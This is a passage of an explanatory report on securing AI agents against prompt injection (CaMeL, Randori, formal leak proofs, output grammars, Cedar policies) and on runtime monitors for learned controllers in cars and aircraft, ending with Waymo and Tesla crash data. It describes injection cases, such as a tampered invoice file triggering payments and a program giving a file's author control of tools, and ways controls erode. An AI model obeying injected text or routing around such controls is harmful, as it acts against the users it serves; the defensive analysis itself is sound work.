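| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
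|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

The margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more because there are only 16 different tasks, but the drop when the checks are on is large for both models. The checks stopped CaMeL from completing almost half the tasks it could otherwise do. They prevented very few attacks, because only 5 of 622 had succeeded without them. For about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the program would never call, so writing the program in advance was usually enough to defeat it.

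The benchmark alone is too little evidence to show that the checks aren't worthwhile, though a deployer might draw that conclusion from it.

The benchmark contains a fixed set of known attacks, and an attacker who had studied the shop's assistant would probably succeed more often. The checks are also worth more where a single successful attack would be very expensive.

Randori, whose checks were always on, completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. This is partly because Randori's planner can approve a particular piece of outside data for a particular use before seeing any of the data. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability with two of the models, completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26. Both results are still well above CaMeL's 18, so most of the difference comes from something else. Randori also tests and revises its program on a simulated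 bank account until it runs without errors, so error messages caused by hostile data can't influence the program it runs on the real account.

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asks the agent to pay a bill as described in a text file, but someone has replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this, because the user has told the agent to trust the file. If the shop's manager asks an assistant to pay whatever an invoice says, only a spending limit or a person who checks the invoice can protect the shop.

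### What has been proved and where information still leaks

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's labels. In some cases a program could reveal private data by skipping a step, because the interpreter updated labels only for steps that ran. Inserting untrusted text into a longer string could also make the text count as trusted. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks what a failure reveals. Garby and colleagues wrote Randori's interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that data cannot affect results that its label bars it from affecting. The proof applies to every program in the language, but it doesn't rule out what someone can learn from whether a program finishes, and it makes a deliberate exception for the planner's permission to use outside data.

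In an analysis of November 2026, Dongol asks instead whether an injection reveals anything that the agent would not have revealed anyway. Dongol compares each agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same controls but never obeys outside text. The real agent passes if any private fact an attacker could learn through an injection could also be learned by sending the imaginary agent an ordinary message. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting passes even if an injection makes it send the calendar, because a polite request would have worked too. It fails if an injection makes it send a password reset code that no ordinary message would have obtained.

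The main theorem is that injections reveal nothing extra if, when the agent first reads outside text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. This holds for any plan and any text the model mistakes for an instruction. The timing matters, because an agent that loses its tools a step after reading an email can leak information in between. The Isabelle proof checker verified the theorem and the verdicts on 25 small example agents.

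The theorem holds only if each injection causes at most one tool call and when the model obeys does not depend on private data. Every call must also go through the controls, and a refused call must leave no trace the attacker can see. The attacker is assumed to see the contents and order of messages but not their exact timing. The theorem does not require the agent to be useful, so an agent that can do nothing passes. The kettle assistant would pass if it lost the ability to send email after reading the supplier's message, but then it could not reply.

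Asking the manager to approve the exact text of a reply can restore the ability to send one, because only that text can then go out. If the manager approves just "one email", an injected call can use up the approval and send something else. Even when the exact text is approved, an attacker who can time the reply may learn whether a private value matches that text.

Dongol's examples also show what labels add to the two-model design. Without labels, a quarantined model that reads private notes and a stranger's email together can copy the notes into its answer, which the plan then sends. CaMeL-style labels prevent this whatever the quarantined model does, but they also block the honest reply, because the system computed it from the notes. The kettle assistant had the same problem, which helps explain why CaMeL completed so few tasks with its checks on.

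The labels can still miss information that a choice reveals. Suppose the program sends the supplier "yes" or "no" depending on what the quarantined model answers. Both words pass the check because neither is private, but the supplier can learn something about the private data behind the answer from which word it receives. CaMeL has a strict mode, meant to close this gap, that also labels values according to the conditions that led to them. Dongol has not yet analysed this mode.

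For the refund shop, the most important limit of Dongol's analysis is that it covers only information leaks, not harmful actions that leak nothing, such as a refund to the wrong person. It also leaves out agents in which the model chooses every step, because they have no fixed plan to compare against. The proof by Garby and colleagues is closer to what the shop needs for payments. If the program makes no exceptions, a payment tool that requires trusted inputs will never act on an amount from a stranger's message.

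### Output grammars

How well the two-model design works depends on what the quarantined model can return, which a grammar can restrict. A grammar is a set of rules for what text is allowed. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and before each choice, software removes the tokens that would break the rules. If the grammar allows only a whole number from 0 to 9,999, the answer cannot contain a sentence, whatever the model has read.

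Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor. If the summary is a form with no free-text fields, it leaves no room for an injected instruction. A single "other comments" field would make injection possible again. A grammar also doesn't ensure that an answer is true, so a hostile report can still make the kettle total wrong.

Forcing a model to use a fixed format can lower its accuracy, but this seems to depend on how the developer does it. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that strict formats made models worse at reasoning, though they sometimes helped with classification. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng et al., 2025) instead found gains of up to 4% on reasoning when software enforced the format during generation. *CRANE* (Banerjee et al., 2025) argues that a grammar that allows only the final answer leaves the model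 no room to work the problem out, which could reconcile the two results. When the model could reason freely and the grammar applied only to the formal parts of its output, accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points over the alternatives tested.

The shop could do the same by letting the quarantined model reason in ordinary text and then give a number in the required form. The software would have to discard the reasoning, since it could contain anything. The 2025 experiments mostly used small open models, so the shop should test the effect on its own model and task.

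An unfamiliar language can cause failures too. Garby and colleagues think Randori failed some tasks because models have seen a great deal of Python and none of the new language. Even with CaMeL's restricted Python, Nikolaou and colleagues sometimes had to ask the model to rewrite programs that used operations their checker did not support.

### Policies that software can check in advance

CaMeL restricts the language of the plan, but its policies are ordinary Python functions, which are easy to write and hard to check, like other programs in powerful languages. A restricted policy language avoids this difficulty. One well-known example is Amazon's Cedar, which Cutler and colleagues described in *Cedar* (2024). A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a particular user or program under stated conditions. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action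 overrides any rule that permits it.

Cedar has no loops, and software can translate its rules into logical formulas that let a solver determine whether a property holds for every possible request. The shop could prove that its rules never allow a refund above $95. After an edit, it could prove that the new rules permit nothing that the old ones refused, or find a rule that can never apply because another always overrides it. Testing can find some of these mistakes, but a proof also covers the requests that weren't tested.

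The proof covers the rules but not the facts that the shop's software supplies. If a rule requires a completed fraud check and the software wrongly records one, Cedar will permit the refund. Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so it can enforce a cap on total refunds only if the software supplies a running total.

Rules about the order of actions need a different kind of check. Nikolaou and colleagues built one for CaMeL's programs that runs before the agent calls any tool. The check turns a program into a map of all the steps the program could take, then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check may reject a safe program but won't miss a violation because a loop ran longer than expected. If the check finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns a description of it to the model, which can then rewrite the program.

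For the refund shop, a rule could require a fraud check before every payment. This would catch missing calls, the most common error Borman and colleagues found, before any money moves. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven broadly similar rules with programs they wrote to break them. Their check caught all seven violations, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to show what CaMeL cannot express, so the result demonstrates a new ability but is little evidence of how often such errors occur.

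The advance check could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. Most of the other six depended on facts that are available only when the program runs, such as who can open a file. A deployer who uses both checks can reject many bad programs before they run and leave the interpreter to check the rest.

### How restrictions erode

One general-purpose tool can undo the limits on all the others. Suppose the shop's assistant has twelve narrow tools, and the manager asks for a chart of returns by month. A programmer could write a chart tool, but it is quicker to add a tool that runs any Python code the model writes. If that code runs with the assistant's login, it can do everything the other twelve tools can. It can send email without using the email tool, so the policy on that tool can no longer block forbidden emails. Dongol's theorem no longer applies either, because some actions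 now bypass the controls.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a database assistant that writes SQL queries to fetch data, and Python to analyse the results and draw charts. They consider the queries easier to contain, because SQL is a specialised language and databases have their own access controls. The Python needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it requires. A sandbox without a network connection or any passwords would let the shop's assistant draw its chart but not send anything. The chart could still reveal private data to whoever sees it.

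Narrow tools can also add up to something more powerful. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent that can either read email or fetch web pages is secure, but one that can do both leaks data. The shop therefore needs to recheck the whole set of tools whenever it adds one.

A model can rebuild a general-purpose agent from restricted parts. One AgentDojo task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With the policy checks off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could make any tool call the file named. The program was valid in the restricted language, but it gave whoever wrote the file control of the tools, and two attacks succeeded this way. The request required that much freedom, so the shop also has to decide which requests its assistant should refuse.

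People also weaken restrictions over time. If the checks block honest replies several times a day, staff will ask for exceptions or approve messages without reading them, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions. The shop can reduce this pressure by recording what the checks block and what staff use the general tools for. If most requests for Python are for the same monthly chart, a programmer can replace Python with a chart tool.

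## Placing a verified check around a learned component

Checking a program before it runs works well for an email assistant, because its designers can say in advance which actions to forbid. It works less well for a learned component that steers a car. A grammar can limit steering commands to 30 degrees either way, but whether steering 10 degrees left is safe depends on whether a cyclist is there at that moment. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and spacecraft therefore check such components while they operate.

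### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Lui Sha in 2001. A high-performing but unverified controller runs the machine most of the time. A runtime monitor tracks the machine's state, and a verified fallback takes over when the monitor rejects the controller's next action.

The fallback can be far less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A car's learned component may handle junctions and roundabouts, while its fallback only brakes to a stop. In shielding, the monitor can instead reject or change a single action and leave the controller in charge. The refund shop's payment cap is a simple shield. When it blocks a $500 refund, a clerk handles that request and the agent moves on to the next.

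The unverified controller can be a person. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, gives the example of a system on military jets that warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. In May 2016, the system pulled a jet out of a dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground after the pilot had passed out.

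In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the monitor switches to the fallback whenever the learned component's action could take the machine out of the recoverable region *R* before the next check. *R* is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. It contains no unsafe state, and if the fallback acts from any state in *R*, the next state is also in *R*.

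If the machine starts in *R*, it never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the learned component proposes. At each step, either the monitor accepts an action that keeps the machine in *R*, or the fallback acts and keeps it there. This proof requires a correct model of how the machine moves and an accurate reading of its current state, but no facts about the learned component.

This problem is easier for the refund shop because it can set a request aside for a clerk at almost any point before it pays or sends a reply.

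Some designs check the fallback while the machine is running, so engineers do not have to verify it in advance. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), the monitor checks and stores a sequence of backup commands. If the monitor cannot approve the next action, the machine carries out the stored sequence.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback takes 0.5 seconds to start braking, then slows the car at 6 m/s². The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m while braking, so it needs 43.3 m to stop.

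If the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 m between checks. The monitor therefore has to hand over as soon as it measures a gap of less than 45.3 m, which is the 43.3 m minimum plus those 2 m. If it waited for the gap to reach 43.3 m, it could measure 44 m at one check and 42 m at the next, which is too short.

Even this assumes that the learned component holds its speed until the next check. If it could accelerate at 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the car could travel slightly further and need more distance to stop, so the handover gap would have to rise to about 46.5 m. The monitor has to allow for the worst action the component could take before the next check.

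Checking once a second would add 20 m instead of 2 m. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) shows how software can prove that a monitor checks often enough and that the machine returns to a lower level of risk within a set time.

### Monitors that act too early or too late

The handover gap depends heavily on the road.

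| Braking the car can achieve | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Handover gap with checks every 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 43.3 m | 45.3 m |
| 4 m/s² | 60.0 m | 62.0 m |
| 2 m/s² | 110.0 m | 112.0 m |

If the monitor is set for braking at 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4, it takes control at 45.3 m and the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. The switching rule works as written, but the braking model behind it is wrong. If the monitor is always set for 2 m/s², it takes control on dry roads more than 60 m earlier than necessary, and the learned component will rarely finish an ordinary stop.

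Measuring the road's grip while driving would avoid both errors, but the machine would then have to recompute the recoverable region for current conditions, which may be too much work for a small processor. Working out the region in advance needs little computing power on board but makes the monitor very conservative. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off and combines the two approaches, preparing part of the answer in advance and adjusting it on board. In a path-following test, the machine stayed within a metre of its path with about one brief handover per run.

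A monitor that checks only what the fallback could do can also interrupt good behaviour. Suppose the learned component has begun to change lanes and will pass the obstacle comfortably. At 45 m, a monitor that only checks whether the car could still stop in its lane will brake anyway. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three monitoring methods, calls this problem underappreciated. One of the three, gatekeeper, also checks whether the fallback could safely take over later. If the car will be clear of the obstacle's lane in a second and could brake safely from there, gatekeeper lets the lane change continue. This can keep the learned component in control for much longer if the monitor can predict the lane change accurately.

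#### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback keeps control permanently once it has taken over. That is acceptable for a car that has stopped at the roadside, but it ends most missions. They suggest simulating the learned component briefly and returning control to it only if it would not trigger another switch. A simpler rule is to wait until the machine is well inside the recoverable region.

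If the learned component regains control as soon as the danger passes, the machine can switch rapidly between it and the fallback controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts such unlatched designs with latched ones, which keep the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or an operator assessing the problem.

Latching can be a problem for components that can recover by themselves. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, built a learned controller that identifies in flight which of the actuators that turn a spacecraft are faulty. In simulation, it recovered from 97.8% of the faults in which an actuator pushed the wrong way, while a conventional controller that ignored faults recovered from none. But the craft may move wrongly while the controller is identifying the fault. Shojaei found that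 a latched monitor, which put the craft into a safe hold, could stop the controller from completing a recovery it could have made.

The solution was to give the controller a deadline for recovering. A statistical method set the deadline. The controller then stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the monitor still caught its failures to recover. The monitor was justified because even a retrained controller recovered from only 57–67% of faults outside its original training range. A deadline is safe only if the fallback could still save the machine when the deadline expires, so a car 45 m from an obstacle cannot wait for its controller to recover.

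#### When an alarm is worth acting on

*RESCUE* (2026) similarly argues that researchers working on robot arms should evaluate a monitor together with the intervention it triggers. An alarm is useful only if an effective intervention is still possible and would lead to a better outcome than ignoring the alarm.

In an invented example, a robot fails 20 of 1,000 runs. The monitor stops 18 of the failing runs and also 49 that would have succeeded. Each stop takes a minute, so the 67 stops take 67 minutes. If each failure would have wasted ten minutes, the monitor saves 180 minutes and is worthwhile. If each would have wasted three, the monitor is just as accurate but saves only 54 minutes, and the factory would do better to switch it off. The *RESCUE* experiments were all in simulation and every failure was a robot running out of time, so they provide little evidence about robots that break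 things.

### What ASTM and NASA ask for

ASTM F3269, whose title begins *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, sets requirements for this design in unmanned aircraft. ASTM International published the current version in November 2021. The standard covers any function that has not gone through aviation's usual checks on software and hardware development, including machine learning and parts bought from the car industry.

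The standard sets two limits. The outer one marks the edge of acceptable behaviour, and if the aircraft crosses it, the safety system has failed. The monitor's trigger threshold lies inside the outer limit, so the fallback has time to act before the aircraft reaches that limit. In the braking example, the outer limit is contact with the obstacle and the threshold is a gap of 45.3 m at 20 m/s.

The protection applies only where the monitor can detect a problem and the fallback can deal with it. If fog limits the monitor's view to 30 m, a car at 20 m/s is unprotected even though its brakes work. It would have to slow to about 15 m/s, where it needs just under 28 m to stop, including the margin for checks.

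The standard requires designers to develop the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the input checker to the level of assurance that the safety assessment demands, and to quantify the effect of delays. It recommends, but does not require, that they set an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent rapid switching and avoid using a monitor as a substitute for good design of the monitored component.

Brat and Pai's recommendations, which NASA published in January 2023 to inform the American regulator, go further on this last point. Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor be simpler than the system it monitors and as independent of it as possible, so that one fault cannot disable both. They also recommend that engineers verify that the fallback is safe from any state in which the monitor might trigger it. They say developers must still assure the learned component itself, even with a monitor in place.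 ASTM F3269, by contrast, presents monitoring as a way to use components that developers could not assure by traditional methods.

A simple calculation supports NASA's position. Suppose the learned component makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to deal with one such choice in 1,000. An accident then happens about once in a million hours. If the developers rely on the monitor and release a component that makes a dangerous choice every hour, an accident happens about once in 1,000 hours with the same monitor and fallback. The calculation assumes the failures are independent. If the component and the monitor use the same dirty camera, both may miss the same obstacle.

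Brat and Pai acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to fully assure some learned components. This is the drawback of NASA's position, because a regulator who insisted on full assurance would keep those components out of aircraft altogether. Cars already use checks around learned components, including a validation layer at Waymo. The next section describes fallbacks that themselves caused harm.

### Compressing an aircraft's decision table

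Aircraft collision avoidance allows a stricter check, because engineers know what the learned component should output. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of a possible collision and advise how to avoid it. Its designers modelled mathematically how two aircraft may move, with penalties for collisions and needless alerts. A computer then worked backwards through the possible encounters and scored every available manoeuvre in every situation. The aircraft looks up its situation in the resulting table and selects the manoeuvre with the highest score.

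The table for horizontal manoeuvres by unmanned aircraft has seven inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and both speeds. The inputs form a grid of 120 million points, each with five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. These 600 million numbers take up over 2 GB, already reduced from hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that 2 GB was trivial for an ordinary computer but too much for certified aircraft computers, so they wanted to get the table under 120 MB. Certifying new hardware would have been slow and expensive.

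They trained neural networks to approximate the table in 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. A small error in a score matters only if it changes which manoeuvre ranks first, so they penalised the network more for underrating the best manoeuvre or overrating the others. In a comparison of training methods, this penalty preserved 90–94% of the table's turning advice, while the ordinary penalty preserved 72–74%.

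In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one operational measure. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smooth output, which avoids some of the table's errors between grid points. But good averages cannot rule out a rare situation in which the network's output would turn an aircraft towards the other one.

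#### What formal verification could prove

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove facts about 45 prototype networks for this system. Each network had 300 nodes of a common type that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once you know which nodes pass their number on and which output zero, the network is simple arithmetic. But 300 nodes with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

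Their program avoids most of these by splitting a node into its two cases only when necessary. Its name comes from the simplex method for solving systems of linear inequalities, which is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. The program proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Such a proof covers every input in a continuous range.

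The proof also covers only the property stated. A network that never reports "clear" in a close encounter could still turn the wrong way. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers have proved selected properties of these networks but not full agreement with the table. The computation *Reluplex* requires grows exponentially with the size of the network, and none of the tools in a later comparison was both complete and able to handle large networks.

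#### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, avoided needing such a proof by storing the right answer wherever the network is wrong. A program runs the trained network on every point of the table's grid and compares the two answers. Where they differ, it saves the table's answer in a small list of exceptions. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored answer if that point is in the list. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer. The combination is called a Safety Net.

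An earlier group introduced the idea in 2021, and Christensen and colleagues tested it systematically on two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one for horizontal advice and one for vertical. In the best designs, the networks were correct on at least 97% of the grid points. The table below gives sizes in MiB, a unit about 5% larger than a megabyte.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
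|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size of the Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of answers, one byte per point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X needs when stored as a table. By that measure, the horizontal system is about 860 times smaller and the vertical system about 18 times smaller. Each answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor, and ACAS X needs only one answer per second.

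These reductions are misleading because the simplified systems never needed 4 GiB. The horizontal system, for example, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, which removes two of the seven inputs. Christensen and colleagues warn that their sizes don't indicate what a certified ACAS X would need.

The last row of the table is calculated from the number of grid points and is not one of their results. A Safety Net returns only the best manoeuvre at the nearest grid point, so a plain list with one byte per point would give identical answers. That makes a list the least capable mechanism that does the job for these demonstration systems. It would also be smaller than the Safety Net in both cases. They estimate that tighter storage could shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but packing two answers into each byte would shrink the list to 17.4 MiB.

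A network may be worthwhile for the full-size system. The complete specification for unmanned aircraft would have about 1.2 billion grid points in each part of the system, and even a tightly packed list for one part would exceed the 512 MB of memory in a recent flight computer. Nobody can tell from the small systems how long the list of exceptions would be for the full one.

#### What exact agreement covers

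The Safety Net agrees with the table at every grid point. This is a stronger result than any test on a sample could give, but it does not cover the space between the points. In the horizontal system, the grid has a point every 9 degrees and, at long range, every 8,000 feet, though it is much finer at close range. An aircraft 44,500 feet away and 4 degrees to the right is treated as 48,000 feet away and straight ahead. The original 2021 version compared the network and the table over whole regions instead of single points, but only for a small part of the problem.

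The Safety Net also discards the scores, which ACAS X uses to cope with uncertain sensors. Suppose the other aircraft is equally likely to be in either of two positions. In the first, turning left scores 10 and turning right scores 9. In the second, left scores 0 and right scores 8. A system that kept only the best manoeuvre for each position would have left for one and right for the other, with no way to choose between them. Averaging the scores gives 5 for left and 8.5 for right, so right is the better choice. Julian and colleagues designed their network to preserve the scores partly for this reason.

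The method works because the table lists the right answer for every situation on a finite grid, so the program can find every mistake before the aircraft takes off. But if the designers' model of how aircraft move is wrong, the Safety Net will reproduce the table's wrong advice.

Few tasks come with such a table. The refund shop could write one for the age, price and category of an order, but that table would itself be a script, and the shop wouldn't need a network. It wanted a model because it has no table of right answers for customers' letters. A Simplex monitor requires less, because it only has to check whether an action leaves the fallback able to recover, not whether it is the best action. The shop can write a check of that kind for payments, but not for whether a friendly reply is true.

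### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Aviation regulators have published guidance on learned components, but the industry standard meant to support certification is unfinished. The second version of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance, issued in April 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. A proposed third version, from June 2026, would extend the guidance to AI in general and was still open for comment when Christensen and colleagues wrote. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. The industry standard, a joint project of the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE that SAE calls AS6983, was still in development in November 2026, according to *GURU*.

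EASA asks developers to verify the training process and the finished model as well as the surrounding software, and it does not accept statistical testing alone. Developers must also bound how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on its training data, though EASA acknowledges that the usual mathematical bounds are too loose to be useful for large networks.

A Safety Net has no such gap on its grid, because the program has tried every point. The proposed third version splits this objective into a bound that developers calculate beforehand and one they establish by checking the finished model. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets the requirement for a bound checked on the finished model, but that for large networks it doesn't meet the requirement for one calculated beforehand. This is their reading of the guidance for a demonstration system, not a ruling by EASA.

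Aviation grades software by how severe a failure could be, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Researchers have shown that some learned components, such as one that recognises runway signs, can fit the conventional process up to level C. For levels A and B, Christensen and colleagues say the standard methods are insufficient and developers need methods made for AI.

Outside aviation, the basic standard for safety-related electronics is IEC 61508, which covers areas such as machinery and chemical plants. Its 2010 edition predates the widespread use of deep neural networks and mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults. It advises against that use at the top three of its four safety levels, so a designer who wants to use AI this way at those levels has to justify the choice to an assessor. American nuclear regulators are similarly cautious, and *GURU*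 reports that they expect physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance on AI in functional safety but sets no requirements. It discusses both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The second arrangement is close to Simplex and fits the advice from CISA and its partners that plants set thresholds for returning to their non-AI systems.

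## Recognising when the simpler mechanism is less safe

The aircraft and car designs described above rely on the simple part being the safe part, which is often true because engineers can inspect it thoroughly. But a readable rule may still be wrong about the world. Self-driving cars are a good test because their developers tried for years to write down rules for driving, then mostly gave up on that approach.

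### Why developers gave up hand-written driving rules

Waymo and Tesla both run driverless taxis in American cities. Their early software split driving into many parts. Programmers decided what the software recorded about each object on the road, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, and separate code used those records to choose a path.

It was hard to decide what to record. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). For example, a record of a pedestrian's speed and position omits which way their head is turned, which may be the best clue to whether they are about to step off the kerb. A trained network can learn which of these details matter. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company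 had liked separate, explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but had found it very hard to turn human values into code. A programmer would have to specify, for instance, how much passenger discomfort to accept for a slightly wider gap around a cyclist.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes how separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights also became unmaintainable as the service grew. Some of those modules were trained models, so this is an argument against a large collection of narrow models as well as against rules.

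Neither company has published crash rates for its old and new software on the same roads, so the view that hand-written rules were less safe rests on engineers' judgement. That judgement deserves some weight because the two companies reached the same conclusion about rules despite disagreeing about sensors, maps and safety checks.

### How the two designs differ

People call both Tesla's and Waymo's driving systems "end-to-end", but the term has two meanings. It can describe a single network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands, which is Tesla's design. It can also describe training every part of a system on the error in the final driving decision. Waymo trains its system this way but keeps it divided into several parts.

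One part of Waymo's system combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and reacts quickly. A slower part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this model can suggest turning round. A third part uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

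Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the parts of its driving system exchange learned data that people can't read, but also produce a readable list of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Engineers can check that list against what was in the street. If the car responds wrongly to a pedestrian, they can tell whether it failed to detect the person or detected them and chose the wrong action. This is harder to establish when a single network handles everything from camera to steering wheel.

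Waymo also has a separate validation layer on the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. It resembles the runtime monitors described earlier, but Waymo now describes it as "AI-based" and says that it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Even a simple rule such as "never plan a path through a pedestrian" fails if learned software doesn't report the pedestrian. The layer may also be less independent than it sounds, because the part of the system that proposes the path also generates signals for validating it. Without more detail from Waymo, it is hard to judge whether the layer follows NASA's advice to keep a monitor simpler than the system it watches and as independent as possible.

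Understanding AI argues that both sides exaggerate the contrast. Without its fast sensor module, Waymo's system would look much like Tesla's. Wayve, a British company that also promotes a single driving model, shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars, over 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026, were in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been. In September, Waymo (2026) extended the analysis to 270 million miles, and the figure rose to 95%. The table uses the September data. The first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and all the counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

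| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Any injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and estimates of total mileage from the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes.

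Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its estimate of human drivers' injury crashes to include them. Without this adjustment, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer.

Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes its reduction look smaller than it is. But it classes an injury as serious from the police report and leaves the crash out of that category until it has the report, so the latest count could still rise. Because the count is only three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%, treating the human benchmark as exact. The count was already three at the end of March. The reduction then rose from 94% to 95% because Waymo recorded no serious crash in the next three months, when human drivers would have had about eight.

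The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot make the same comparison with sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. The distance driven is too short to show much about deaths alone. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash or death per 80 million miles, so even an average driver would have been in only three or four over this distance.

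The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers removed duplicates and non-crashes from the federal crash reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

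For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, so the lower overall figure seems to come from including minor crashes. However, IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage. Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan, also found the consistency between cities reassuring, in a comment that Waymo published with its June results. Zipper (2026) argued in January, in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, that nobody yet knew the answer. For Waymo's cars on city streets, the evidence since then points fairly clearly to fewer injuries.

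### The closest figures for Tesla

On 22 January 2026, Tesla began removing the employees who sat in the front seat of its robotaxis as safety monitors. Its driverless record is therefore short, and accounts of it conflict.

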